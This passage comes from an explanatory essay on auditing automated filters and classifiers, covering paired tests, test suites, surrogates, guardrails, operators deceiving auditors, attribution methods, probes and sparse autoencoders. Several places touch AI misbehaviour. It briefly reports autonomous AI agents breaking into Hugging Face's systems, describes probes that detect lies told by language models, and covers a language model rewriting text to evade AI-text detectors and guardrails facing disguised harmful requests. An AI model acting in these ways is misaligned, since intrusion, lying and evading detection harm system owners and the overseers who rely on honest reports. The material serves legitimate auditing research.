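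If the decision stays the same, the auditor has ruled out an effect only from the attributes she changed, at the values she tried. The method does not change education or working hours, which also differ between men and women. In Barach's census data, women advanced at 0.078 times the rate of men. Reversing every flagged decision raised this ratio to 0.449, still far below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Legitimate qualifications may explain part of the remaining gap, but the test cannot determine how much.

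Barach had no access to a vendor's product and audited logistic regressions trained for the study. The hiring example used high income as a proxy for being a good candidate, and the model received sex, race and age directly. A real résumé screener may receive none of those three attributes. Amazon's screener penalised mentions of women's colleges and sports, so an auditor who changed only the applicant's first name could have missed the bias.

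### Test suites for known difficulties

An auditor who knows where filters tend to fail can write test cases for each difficulty. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech in *HateCheck*. They listed difficulties from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. The result was 29 tests with 3,728 short cases. Five annotators judged every case, and the researchers dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They also left out humour, because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

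Eighteen of the tests contain hateful statements, and the other eleven contain acceptable statements that closely resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants", or a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. A filter that reacts to keywords fails on these contrasts. In December 2020, Perspective API caught about 90% of the hateful cases, but it correctly classified as acceptable only 5 of 133 statements like "No Muslim deserves to die".

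SiftNinja, a commercial competitor, passed 96% of those same statements, but it caught only 9% of the hateful cases, so it was passing nearly everything. A high pass rate on acceptable cases means little unless the filter also catches their hateful counterparts.

Newer models still get some of these contrasts wrong. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), the language model Llama-3 was wrong on 94% of the cases that quote hate speech to denounce it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way. WildGuard, a program that screens requests to chatbots, flagged every such example, so it cannot have distinguished these uses from hostile ones.

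Failing a test shows that a filter has a specific weakness, but not what causes it. Röttger and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture but different training data, and the two failed on different cases. This suggests that the data caused the difference, but the tests alone can't confirm it. Passing a test is even weaker evidence. The test for innocent words that resemble slurs has 30 cases, all written by the researchers, so a perfect score shows that the filter handles those 30 and probably similar ones, but doesn't measure its error rate on real posts. The cases are also public, so a developer can train a filter on them.

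### Imitating the filter with a simpler model

A surrogate model is a simpler model that the auditor fits to the filter's outputs. She submits a few thousand items, records the scores, and trains a readable model, such as a weighted sum of a few features, to predict them. She then tests the surrogate on items she did not use for training.

If the surrogate predicts the filter's decisions well, the auditor has a description that holds for items like those she tested. The filter may still work quite differently inside, and the description may fail on other kinds of items. If the surrogate predicts badly, the filter relies on something the surrogate cannot express. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, found that a linear surrogate became less accurate when the original model relied heavily on interactions between features.

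High overall agreement between a surrogate and the filter can hide errors concentrated in one group. A surrogate that matches the filter on 98% of 10,000 items could be wrong about every member of a group with 200 items. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a surrogate's agreement with a text model rose with the number of queries, but the surrogate needed roughly 500 to 750 queries to reliably reproduce the difference in the model's accuracy between groups.

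### A blinded test with planted flaws

In a real audit, nobody knows how many flaws the auditor has missed, so Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws themselves. They first trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial. Some predicted death within six months, and the others predicted death or dependency at six months. The models covered four designs, from logistic regression to neural networks, and all used the same 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was drowsy. Liu and Yang then made three faulty copies of each model, giving them 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

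Each faulty copy had one flaw. Some underestimated the risk of patients who met a particular set of two or three conditions, so that a predicted risk of 50%, for example, became 27%. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that being drowsy, for instance, lowered the predicted risk. In the rest, the predicted risk jumped or dropped suddenly at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

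OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, without being told which had flaws. It could write and run code, but the code could get only predictions from the models. Liu and Yang set the scoring rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on one model, whose reversed risk factor had the weakest effect of any the researchers reversed. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the result is equivalent to about 24 independent trials, and the true success rate could be as low as 80%.

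A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. It had an unfair advantage, because they knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds of flaw, so the test doesn't show how well the model would find kinds it hadn't been told about. A general auditor would be most useful for finding those.

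GPT-6 Astra made 1,089 reports of problems that a program could check against the audited model, and 655 (60%) failed the check, usually because the effect was smaller than the rules required. When Liu and Yang looked more closely, they found that 412 of the failed reports described a real effect that was too small to count, and another 79 were true of at least 5% of patients. They could not find the remaining 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, in the model at all.

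In all but one of the successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem listed. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, so a reader can't tell from the order whether the first entry is serious. Liu and Yang recommend having a program check each report with further queries before anyone reads it.

Seeing the weights made almost no difference to how well GPT-6 Astra could approximate the two clean neural networks. The surrogate models it wrote as part of its audits accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' log-odds when it saw the weights and 94.7% when it did not. The comparison covered only these two networks and did not include the search for planted flaws.

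Their earlier study with simulated patients supports the same conclusion. With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, including 12 in which it could only query the network. It also found that one network underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65, in all three runs with the weights and all three without. When it had the weights but no tool, it became unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights. For these small networks, the calculation tool mattered much more than access to the weights.

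The surrogates were accurate but hard to read. Across all 32 stroke models, they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in a human analyst's slightly less accurate version. Both were too long for a doctor to work through at a patient's bedside.

### Why text is harder to search

The 25 inputs of the stroke models had names and known ranges, so an auditor could vary each in turn and then try all 300 pairs. One planted flaw reversed the effect of being unconscious and changed the prediction for only 1% of patients. More than a third of random samples of 100 patients would include nobody affected by it. GPT-6 Astra could create an unconscious patient just by setting one input to 1, and it found the flaw in all three runs.

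An auditor cannot try every possible input to a text filter. A vocabulary of 20,000 words contains about 200 million pairs, and testing each pair in just one sentence would take 231 days at ten queries a second. Word order, tone and topic add far more possibilities. The auditor therefore has to guess what might matter before she can test it.

Testing even a few guesses can take a long time. Hartmann and colleagues made about five million queries to study eight minority groups, and Perspective API accepted only one query per second. Under arXiv's monthly submission limit, 50 paired tests would take one author more than four years. Realistically, an auditor needs the operator to give her a copy of the filter that she can query without such limits.

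Liu and Yang could also plant flaws that contradicted medical knowledge. Doctors agree that unconsciousness after a stroke is a bad sign, but there is no comparable knowledge of how much "the" or "horizon" should count in a physics paper. A language model could probably suggest and test thousands of ideas about a text filter, but a good result on the stroke models is weak evidence of how many real flaws it would find in a text filter.

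### Which part of a pipeline made the decision

Many items pass through several screens, but an outsider sees only the final result. If an auditor changes a paragraph in a manuscript and arXiv then rejects it, the change might have affected the subject classifier, another check or a moderator.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots protected by a guardrail, and separated the harmful requests refused by the guardrail from those refused by the chatbot itself. A guardrail is a program that checks each request before the chatbot receives it. When it blocks a request, the user gets a fixed message and the chatbot never answers. The researchers could therefore count the guardrail's blocks by looking for that exact message, and credit the remaining refusals to the chatbot.

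The guardrail's share of refusals depended heavily on how the harmful requests were presented. When they arrived as disguised text, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 and the chatbots refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail produced 41–45% of the refusals. When they arrived as images, which WildGuard cannot process, its share was 0%. When the researchers gave WildGuard the original, undisguised requests, which no real guardrail would receive, its share was 99%.

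A count of total refusals doesn't show whether the guardrail or the chatbot behind it refused. One comparison tested the same chatbot behind two different guardrails. The system with the first guardrail refused 100 of 100 requests, and the guardrail produced 99 of those refusals. The system with the second refused 91, and the guardrail produced none of them.

A component's share of the refusals still does not measure the harm it prevents. In another test, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests that arrived as plain text. Without any guardrail, the chatbot gave a harmful answer to only 3 of them, so WildGuard prevented at most three harmful answers.

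To measure what a filter adds, the operator has to run the same items with and without it. Suppose a preprint server receives 100 unacceptable papers. The filter alone would stop 80, moderators reading everything would stop 70, and the two together would stop 90. If the filter comes first, the records will show 80 rejections by the filter and 10 by the moderators. But switching the filter off would let through only 20 more papers, provided the moderators had time to read them all. An outside auditor can't run this experiment alone. At a minimum, she needs the operator to record which stage stopped each item or to let her query the filter separately.

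### Rare triggers and unnatural edits

Random samples often miss rare triggers, and chosen inputs help only if the auditor thinks of the trigger. Someone testing how a Reddit bot handles transgender issues would be unlikely to try the word "entrenched". Complaints are a good source of test inputs because the people who make them have already run into the trigger.

Edits can also produce text that nobody would write. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) warns that altering inputs can make them unlike anything the model was trained on. If an auditor deletes every "the" from a manuscript and the filter flags it, the filter may be reacting to broken English in general. Röttger and colleagues guarded against this by letting their annotators mark cases as unrealistic. Only 23 of the original 3,901 cases were marked, each by a single annotator.

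Some sentences have no natural counterpart. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) counts 132 sentence templates in HateCheck that are tied to particular groups, most of them involving reclaimed slurs. Swapping in another group's name would change their meaning. Real pairs, such as manuscripts before and after professional editing, avoid artificial wording, but the two versions usually differ in many ways.

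### When the filter changes or the operator notices

An operator may retrain the filter halfway through an audit. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when researchers rescored old texts with Perspective API, about 10,000 texts in a widely used collection went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic texts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a benchmark. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Jigsaw had retrained the service without announcing it.

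An auditor who tested one group's posts in January and another's in June could mistake a change in the filter for bias. To avoid this, she can submit both items in each pair at nearly the same time, in random order, and resubmit a fixed set of items every week to see whether their scores move. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their paired tests after about three months and got consistent results. Perspective API shuts down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to repeat the tests on it after that.

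An operator may also treat the auditor's queries differently from everyone else's. Internal documents cited in a Reuters investigation published by Carrier Management (2025) show that Meta identified the search terms that people in Japan, including regulators, used to find scam advertisements in its public Ad Library. Staff then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta's spokesperson said this was not misleading because the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms. Even so, the searches no longer gave regulators a fair picture of how many scams remained.

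A dishonest operator would need to change very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an audit that compares how often two groups get a favourable decision. To hide a gap that is too large, the operator must change at least this many answers:

(true gap − permitted gap) × number of items from the smaller group

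With 200 items from each group and a gap that exceeds the limit by 0.01, two false answers can be enough to bring the gap within the limit. An auditor who already knew the true answers to 20 of the 400 items would have only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the two.

Their remedy is to make the operator answer a much larger set of items. The auditor then retrieves only the answers she wants, using a cryptographic method that prevents the operator from learning which ones she chose. By the same formula, the operator would have to give at least 200 false answers to hide the gap across 40,000 items, half from each group.

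To detect false answers, the auditor still needs something to compare them with. She can submit some of the same items through an ordinary user's account, where the operator has no reason to suspect an audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes comparing the filter's answers with those of models she would expect for the same task. A mismatch with those models may have an innocent explanation, since the operator's model could simply be different from them. An innocent explanation is much less likely if the same version of the filter gives her and the ordinary account different answers to the same item.

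## Looking inside the filter: weights, attributions and learned features

An auditor who can only submit inputs learns about a filter from the inputs she thinks to try. With inside access, she can also examine the model's weights, internal activity or training data. Burrell's 2016 paper on opacity gives a small example of what this reveals, using a spam filter simple enough to read in full.

The filter was a linear model that checked an email for 1,899 words and added up the weights of those it found. "Our" counted 0.50 towards spam and "click" 0.46. "Nigeria" had a weight of about −0.002, so it counted very slightly in an email's favour, even though many people know of scams that claim to come from there. Burrell also tested a scam email, which passed the filter after Burrell removed the references to money and the word "please".

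Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a similar filter starts from a constant of −0.80 and flags any email whose total is above zero. A scam email mentions a sum of money (+0.30), contains "please" (+0.25), and uses 65 other words from the list, whose weights average +0.01:

−0.80 + 0.30 + 0.25 + (65 × 0.01) = 0.40

Without the money, the total is 0.10 and the filter still flags the email. Without "please" as well, the total is −0.15 and the email passes. The email would also pass if the scammer kept both and dropped the 65 other words, which would bring the total to −0.25. Nobody would pick out any of those 65 words as a sign of spam, yet together they add more to the total than the money and "please" combined.

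Anyone who has the 1,899 weights can check this decision by hand and, strictly speaking, could work out every other decision the same way. But the filter's only condition for flagging a message is that the total exceeds zero, and an enormous number of word combinations meet it. Mentioning money is neither necessary nor sufficient for a flag. If a sender asks what the filter forbids, the operator can't give an answer shorter than the full calculation.

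The weights are still useful. An auditor who sees 0.50 beside "our" can ask how the filter treats small firms that write about "our customers", and she can look for weights on nationalities. She has to interpret small weights carefully, though. "Nigeria" may have a weight near zero because other words in the same scams already distinguish those scams from ordinary mail.

### Scoring the words in one decision

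In a deep neural network, no single weight corresponds to a word, so attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to one decision. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts in language technology, who mentioned the methods SHAP (eight experts) and LIME (seven) most often.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a plain weighted sum, the gradients are just the weights. For a logistic regression, the gradient is the weight multiplied by score × (1 − score). A weight of 2.1 for "pills" therefore gives a gradient of 0.53 when the score is 0.5, but only 0.02 when it is 0.99. Every word's gradient shrinks in this way as the score approaches 0 or 1. Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, avoids this by adding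 up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

Other methods hide whole words and watch the score. Suppose an email contains "free" and "pills", and a filter gives these scores when some of the words are hidden:

| Words left visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "free" only | 0.20 |
| "pills" only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Occlusion hides one word at a time and records the drop in the filter's score. The drop is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 for "free" and 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 for "pills".

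SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It averages what a word adds over every order in which the words could appear. "Free" adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes after "pills", so its score is 0.30. "Pills" adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes after "free", so its score is 0.50. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) explains that SHAP scores computed in full always add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the baseline, which here is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The occlusion scores add up to 1.20 because each includes the extra effect of the two words appearing together.

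LIME hides random selections of words, fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, and reports the weights. The fit gives more influence to versions close to the original. In this example, LIME would give "free" a weight between 0.30 and 0.50 and "pills" a weight between 0.50 and 0.70, depending on how much more influence the close versions get.

All three methods describe the same filter correctly, but each measures something different, so an auditor who reads that "free" contributed 0.30 needs to know what the method measured. Longer texts have too many possible selections of visible words to test them all (more than 10⁴⁵ for a text of 150 words), so in practice SHAP has to group words or take samples, and LIME can give a different result each time it runs.

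### What tests of attributions found

Early doubts about attributions came from work on image models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked whether the attributions changed. They reasoned that a method that gives the same picture before and after cannot be explaining what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation, a widely used method, still highlighted the same outline of a bird after they had randomized the whole network, while plain gradients changed, as they should. They also found that some attributions looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. This similarity helps explain why people had found the attributions convincing.

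*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of such tests depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the correct label, Guided Backpropagation passed. This weakens the case against that method, but an auditor with inside access can still scramble the weights as an easy check on any attribution.

Practitioners had noticed that the methods contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a loan refusal for which one method showed a past bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants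 either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

In the same year, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. For example, suppose a spam score rises with each link up to five and falls slowly after that. An email with eight links still scores higher than one with none, so SHAP gives the links a positive attribution. A reader might conclude that a ninth link would raise the spam score, but it would lower it. The theorem does not imply that such failures happen in every case. Bilodeau and colleagues add that once the question is precise, querying the model repeatedly can work better than many attribution methods.

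Explanations are harder to check for detectors of AI-written text than for most filters, because people have little idea which words should matter. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested explanation methods on documents that combined human and machine sentences. If the detector classified such a document as machine-written, the word with the highest attribution should usually come from a machine sentence. SHAP's top word came from the right kind of sentence 69% of the time, compared with 57% for random scores and 55% for LIME.

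They also masked the ten words that each method ranked highest in documents the detectors had classified correctly. Masking SHAP's words made the detectors misclassify about 50% of these documents, but masking ten random words caused as many errors. The gaps themselves probably disrupted the detectors, in which case the test shows little about which words had mattered. SHAP and LIME both compute their scores from masked text, so the same problem may affect the scores.

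In one part of the study, 36 computer science students tried to predict a detector's decisions before and after seeing explanations of its other decisions. Among students who saw LIME explanations, accuracy fell from 74% to 64%, yet they rated their explanations more useful than the other groups rated theirs. SHAP and a method that produces if-then rules made no significant difference. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The drop for LIME is harder to dismiss, and because of it auditors should not judge an explanation by how helpful it feels.

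Attribution methods still disagree when applied to newer models. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) applied five methods to a program that sorts medical abstracts by type of disease, and compared the 20 words each method ranked as most important. The average overlap was 0.27 on a scale where 1 means identical lists, which is equivalent to two lists sharing eight or nine of their 20 words. Overlap was lowest, at 0.17, for the vague category of general conditions, where the program also recognised only 6% of abstracts correctly. The paper suggests treating disagreement as a warning that a prediction is unreliable. That may be right, but it compared the methods on only one abstract per category, so the differences in overlap between categories could reflect which five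 abstracts were picked.

### When the tests disagree too

When attributions conflict, testing may not settle which one is faithful, meaning which one accurately reflects the model's behaviour. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, comprehensiveness, removes the words that an explanation names and measures how far the score drops. Another, sufficiency, keeps only those words and measures how much of the score remains.

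Suppose an email contains "pills", "tablets" and "buy", and scores 0.90. One explanation attributes the score to "pills" and another to "buy". "Pills" alone scores 0.70 and "buy" alone scores 0.40, so the first explanation is better on sufficiency. But removing "pills" lowers the score only to 0.85, because "tablets" has the same effect, while removing "buy" lowers it to 0.70, so the second explanation is better on comprehensiveness.

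Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is the correct one, and that anyone choosing between them must justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. In this example, a sender who wants to know which single word to change should prefer comprehensiveness, while an auditor who suspects that one word is enough for the filter to reject an email should prefer sufficiency.

A written explanation can match a filter's attribution scores and still misrepresent the filter. *NotAI.AI* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text in which a language model turns SHAP scores into written explanations. Two other language models judged 500 of these explanations. One found that 98.8% described the direction of each feature's effect correctly, and the other found that 95.4% did. The judges agreed on 94.9% of cases, but their kappa was only 0.13. They compared the explanations with the SHAP scores,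 so their ratings don't show whether the scores represent the detector accurately.

### Probes and learned features

Attributions apply to individual words, but a filter may respond to something broader, such as an apologetic tone or a writer's first language. An auditor can look for this in the network's internal activity, meaning the numbers its layers produce as it processes a text.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of an item from the filter's internal activity. To test whether a manuscript filter encodes the author's native language, the auditor runs a few thousand manuscripts through it, records the activity in one layer, and trains a logistic regression to predict the language from that activity. If the probe predicts well on manuscripts it was not trained on, that layer contains information about the author's native language. The filter may still not use this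 information. To check, the auditor can alter the activity so that the probe no longer works and see whether the filter's decisions change.

A failed probe is also informative. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical chatbot suspected of flattering its users' political views. If no classifier can predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that it doesn't flatter those views than any number of conversations in which it shows no sign of doing so. However, a better probe might succeed where a weak one failed.

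A probe can also learn the wrong thing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies told by four large language models. The training examples were lies the models were instructed to tell. On new examples of the same kind, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On lies that arose in other ways it was 0.67, and on one kind it fell to about 0.5 for two of the models. The probes may partly have been detecting the instruction to lie. Similarly, if an auditor trained a probe for native language on exam essays by learners and newspaper articles by native speakers, the probe might detect exam essays instead.

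A sparse autoencoder can find properties that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe requires the auditor to know what she is looking for. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Suppose two neurons have the values (2, 1) whenever a text mentions pharmacies and (1, 2) whenever it mentions lotteries. Both neurons respond to both topics, but the ratio between their values distinguishes them. A reading of (4, 2) is twice the pharmacy pattern and contains none of the lottery pattern.

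A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of such patterns, called features, and rewrites the activity at each point in a text as a combination of a few of them. Training minimises

(reconstruction error) + λ × (total feature activity)

The first term makes the features account for the original activity, and the second keeps most of them at zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but less accurate.

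The features come without names, so researchers often show a language model passages in which a feature is active and ask it for a short description. They then give the description to a model and ask it to predict where the feature will be active in other passages.

After naming the features, an auditor still has to find out which of them drive a decision. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features, then changed the features directly to measure their effects. SHAP's ranking had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of those effects, and essentially none with their direction. An auditor who can change a feature directly should do that instead of relying on SHAP.

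### A detector of AI text made readable

*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had already used features of this kind to study AI-written text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built working detectors from them. They trained a copy of Gemma, a small language model from Google, to detect AI-written text, using 610,000 documents. They ran sparse autoencoders on four of its layers and had another language model describe each feature in at most 20 words. They kept only the features whose descriptions predicted their activity with a correlation above 0.7. They then classified text with a logistic regression on those features, so each verdict came with a list of described features and their weights.

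They also built a version on features of the original Gemma, which nobody had trained to detect AI text. The table gives the share of AI-written texts that each detector caught when its threshold allowed it to flag 5% of human texts wrongly:

| Detector | Texts like the training data | Unfamiliar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained neural network | 98.9% | 53.2% |
| Readable version of that network | 96.7% | 49.1% |
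| Readable detector built on the original Gemma | 81.4% | 89.2% |
| Conventional detector that counts features of style | 36.2% | 33.6% |

The readable version of the trained network did almost as well as the network itself and failed on unfamiliar texts in much the same way. An entirely new detector did best on those texts. That it is new may not matter to an operator choosing a detector, but an auditor who has to explain the filter already in use cannot substitute a better one. Even the readable version is a separate classifier, and two detectors with similar accuracy can flag different texts, so the auditor would need to check how often it agrees with the original on individual items, as with any surrogate model.

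The features are quite concrete. In a collection of peer reviews from two machine-learning conferences, one feature responded to double colons after bold headings. It was active in 54,293 reviews written by the language model GPT-4o and in 11 written by people. Another responded to the word "thorough" and was active in 79,708 reviews by the model Llama and 9,606 by people. Features that counted towards human authorship included "I" at the start of a sentence and "seems" used to express an opinion.

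People can dispute the features on a list like this. A reviewer who likes bold headings could object to the double-colon feature, and an editor could ask whether it is fair to count the absence of "I" against someone taught never to use it in formal writing. The list also helps explain why every detector the researchers trained was almost perfect on these reviews, a suspicious result. The AI-written reviews apparently shared quirks of formatting. Dugan and colleagues leave open whether a detector should use such quirks, since a quirk that AI text shows consistently is real evidence. On the general collection, one detector's leading features included website code and software licences, which suggests that it partly recognised where a text came from rather than who wrote it.

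To test whether the described features caused the filter's decisions, the researchers had a language model rewrite 1,000 documents from each collection, removing one described feature at a time. If a feature's weight reflected its real effect, removing the feature should have changed the score by a corresponding amount. For peer reviews, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.69 to 0.81, and 89% to 99% of features moved the score in the predicted direction. For the general collection, the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.62, and 60% to 81% of features moved the score in the predicted direction. The rewriting also changed other features, though less than the targeted one, so some of the change in score came from them.

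In a second test, the language model tried to make AI-written documents pass as human. When it was asked only to make the text more human, it changed at most 8.7% of verdicts. When it was given the list of active features and three rounds of rewriting, it changed 60% to 100% of verdicts while altering less than 40% of the text. This is good evidence that the lists capture most of what the detectors respond to. Publishing them would also show cheats how to evade the detectors, and Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for a serious risk of gaming plausibly hold here.

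About half of the descriptions that the researchers checked informally were too broad. Their example is a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the data, the description will be "the word Tom", and it will get a perfect score when tested on the same data. The same language model wrote the descriptions, scored them and did the rewriting. The results therefore show that this model could use the descriptions, but a flagged author might not be able to.

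### Does an audit need inside access?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only submit queries have to guess what to test, cannot study a system's components separately, and may be misled by explanations that rest on outputs alone. They want auditors to have access to the weights, training data, code and documentation.

An auditor who has the weights can calculate which inputs will cause mistakes instead of searching for them. With an image filter, she can use the gradient to work out how to change every pixel at once to cause a mistake. This technique is harder to use on text, which is discrete, but researchers have found workable approximations. She can also use probes and sparse autoencoders, and retrain a copy of the filter to look for abilities that normal use does not bring out.

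Training data can show where a fault came from. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and sexual material that their creators had overlooked. An auditor of a manuscript filter could count the accepted papers by Vietnamese authors in its training data, and check whether one unusually strict moderator had supplied most of the rejections in a field. She could not learn either fact from the filter's weights. But the data show only what the filter could have learned, so she still has to test whether it did.

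Documentation covers who labelled the examples, why the operator set the threshold where it did, when it last retrained the filter, and which faults its staff had found. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows what the operator has already tested can spend her time on something else. The documents can also show that the operator knew about a problem and did nothing, which an auditor could not establish by examining the model.

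In reply to calls for more access, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the necessary minimum and has its own strengths. It works the same way for every type of model and shows how the system actually behaves. It no longer shows this if the operator treats an auditor's queries differently from everyone else's.

Goyal and colleagues found that how much access to a model helps an auditor depends on the task. They used small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how many queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. When the task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, seeing the internal layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by up to 0.10. This is unsurprising, because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs.

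Access mattered far more for catching a dishonest operator who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the decision did no better than chance, however many queries they made. They did better when they could also see the raw score, and better still with the internal layers. One internal layer provided nearly all the benefit for detecting lies by language models. With that layer and 100 transcripts, the AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers.

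The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, so the exact figures will not carry over to a spam filter. Other auditing methods might also do better with the same access. But the pattern fits the planted-flaw study by Liu and Yang, in which seeing the weights made almost no difference to how well an auditor could approximate a small network. An auditor who wants to know a filter's error rates, or compare them between groups, mostly needs more items and better labels. She needs inside access to trace a fault to its cause, to check that the answers she gets are genuine, or to look for triggers she would never guess. For a filter trained on past decisions, the training data and documentation may well help her more than the weights.

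Inside access can also be too narrow to help much. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

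Operators object that giving auditors access exposes trade secrets and private data. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on the operator's computers without copying the weights, having them work in a secure room on site, or binding them by confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. These arrangements would address much of the objection, though an auditor working through the operator's computers still has to trust that those computers are running the filter the public faces.

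Readers can also trust internal evidence more than they should, so its validity has to be tested separately. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) studied audit reports written with the help of language models. As a control, one version supplied internal evidence from a different case. The paper concludes that internal evidence changes what a report cites, but that citing evidence does not show that it is valid.

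### Testing an explanation on new inputs

An auditor can treat every explanation, whether from a weight, an attribution or a described feature, as a guess about how the filter will behave on other text. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used SHAP to examine an abstract about the safety of lung biopsies, which the program had filed under cancer. SHAP attributed this mostly to the word "biopsy". If that is right, replacing "biopsy" with "tissue sampling" should change the category, and adding the word "biopsy" to an abstract about sore throats should push it towards cancer.

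She should write down these predictions before running the test, including roughly how large an effect she expects. The test should use items that weren't used to produce the explanation. It should also include near misses, which differ from the supposed trigger in one detail, and an unrelated change of about the same size.

Suppose a detector's explanation says that it flags peer reviews for having double colons after bold headings. The auditor collects 200 reviews that people wrote before chatbots existed and prepares four versions of each. These are invented results:

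| Version of the 200 reviews | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Original | 4 |
| Bold headings with double colons | 52 |
| Bold headings with single colons | 49 |
| Italic headings with single colons | 5 |

The explanation predicted the second row correctly, so the auditor would have accepted it if she had stopped there. But single colons have nearly the same effect as double colons, so the detector is reacting to the bold headings, and the double colons hardly matter. She now has a better explanation, but she revised it to fit these reviews, so she should test it on another set.

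SAEfarer, a tool presented in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), can make this quicker. It lists the passages in which a feature is active and shows how often the classifier is wrong on them. Users can also type in their own text to see whether it activates the feature, so an auditor can try "Tom" without "Hello" in a few seconds. If she has the weights, she can also switch the feature off inside the network. If switching it off and rewriting the text have the same effect on the decision, the two tests together support the explanation much more strongly than either would alone.

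Once somebody has proposed an explanation, most of the procedure needs only query access, so an outsider can repeat that part. The outsider needs to know how many explanations the auditor tried, because some false ones will pass by chance, just as comparing many groups can turn up a gap that isn't there.

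## Writing the criteria down: what it fixes and what it costs

An operator can spare an auditor much of this guesswork by using a filter that has written criteria from the start. The operator can train a model short enough to read, such as a list of rules or a points system, or write a policy and have a language model apply it. An auditor can check a short model just by reading it. She can learn what the operator wants from a written policy, but she still has to find out whether the language model follows it.

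### Models short enough to read

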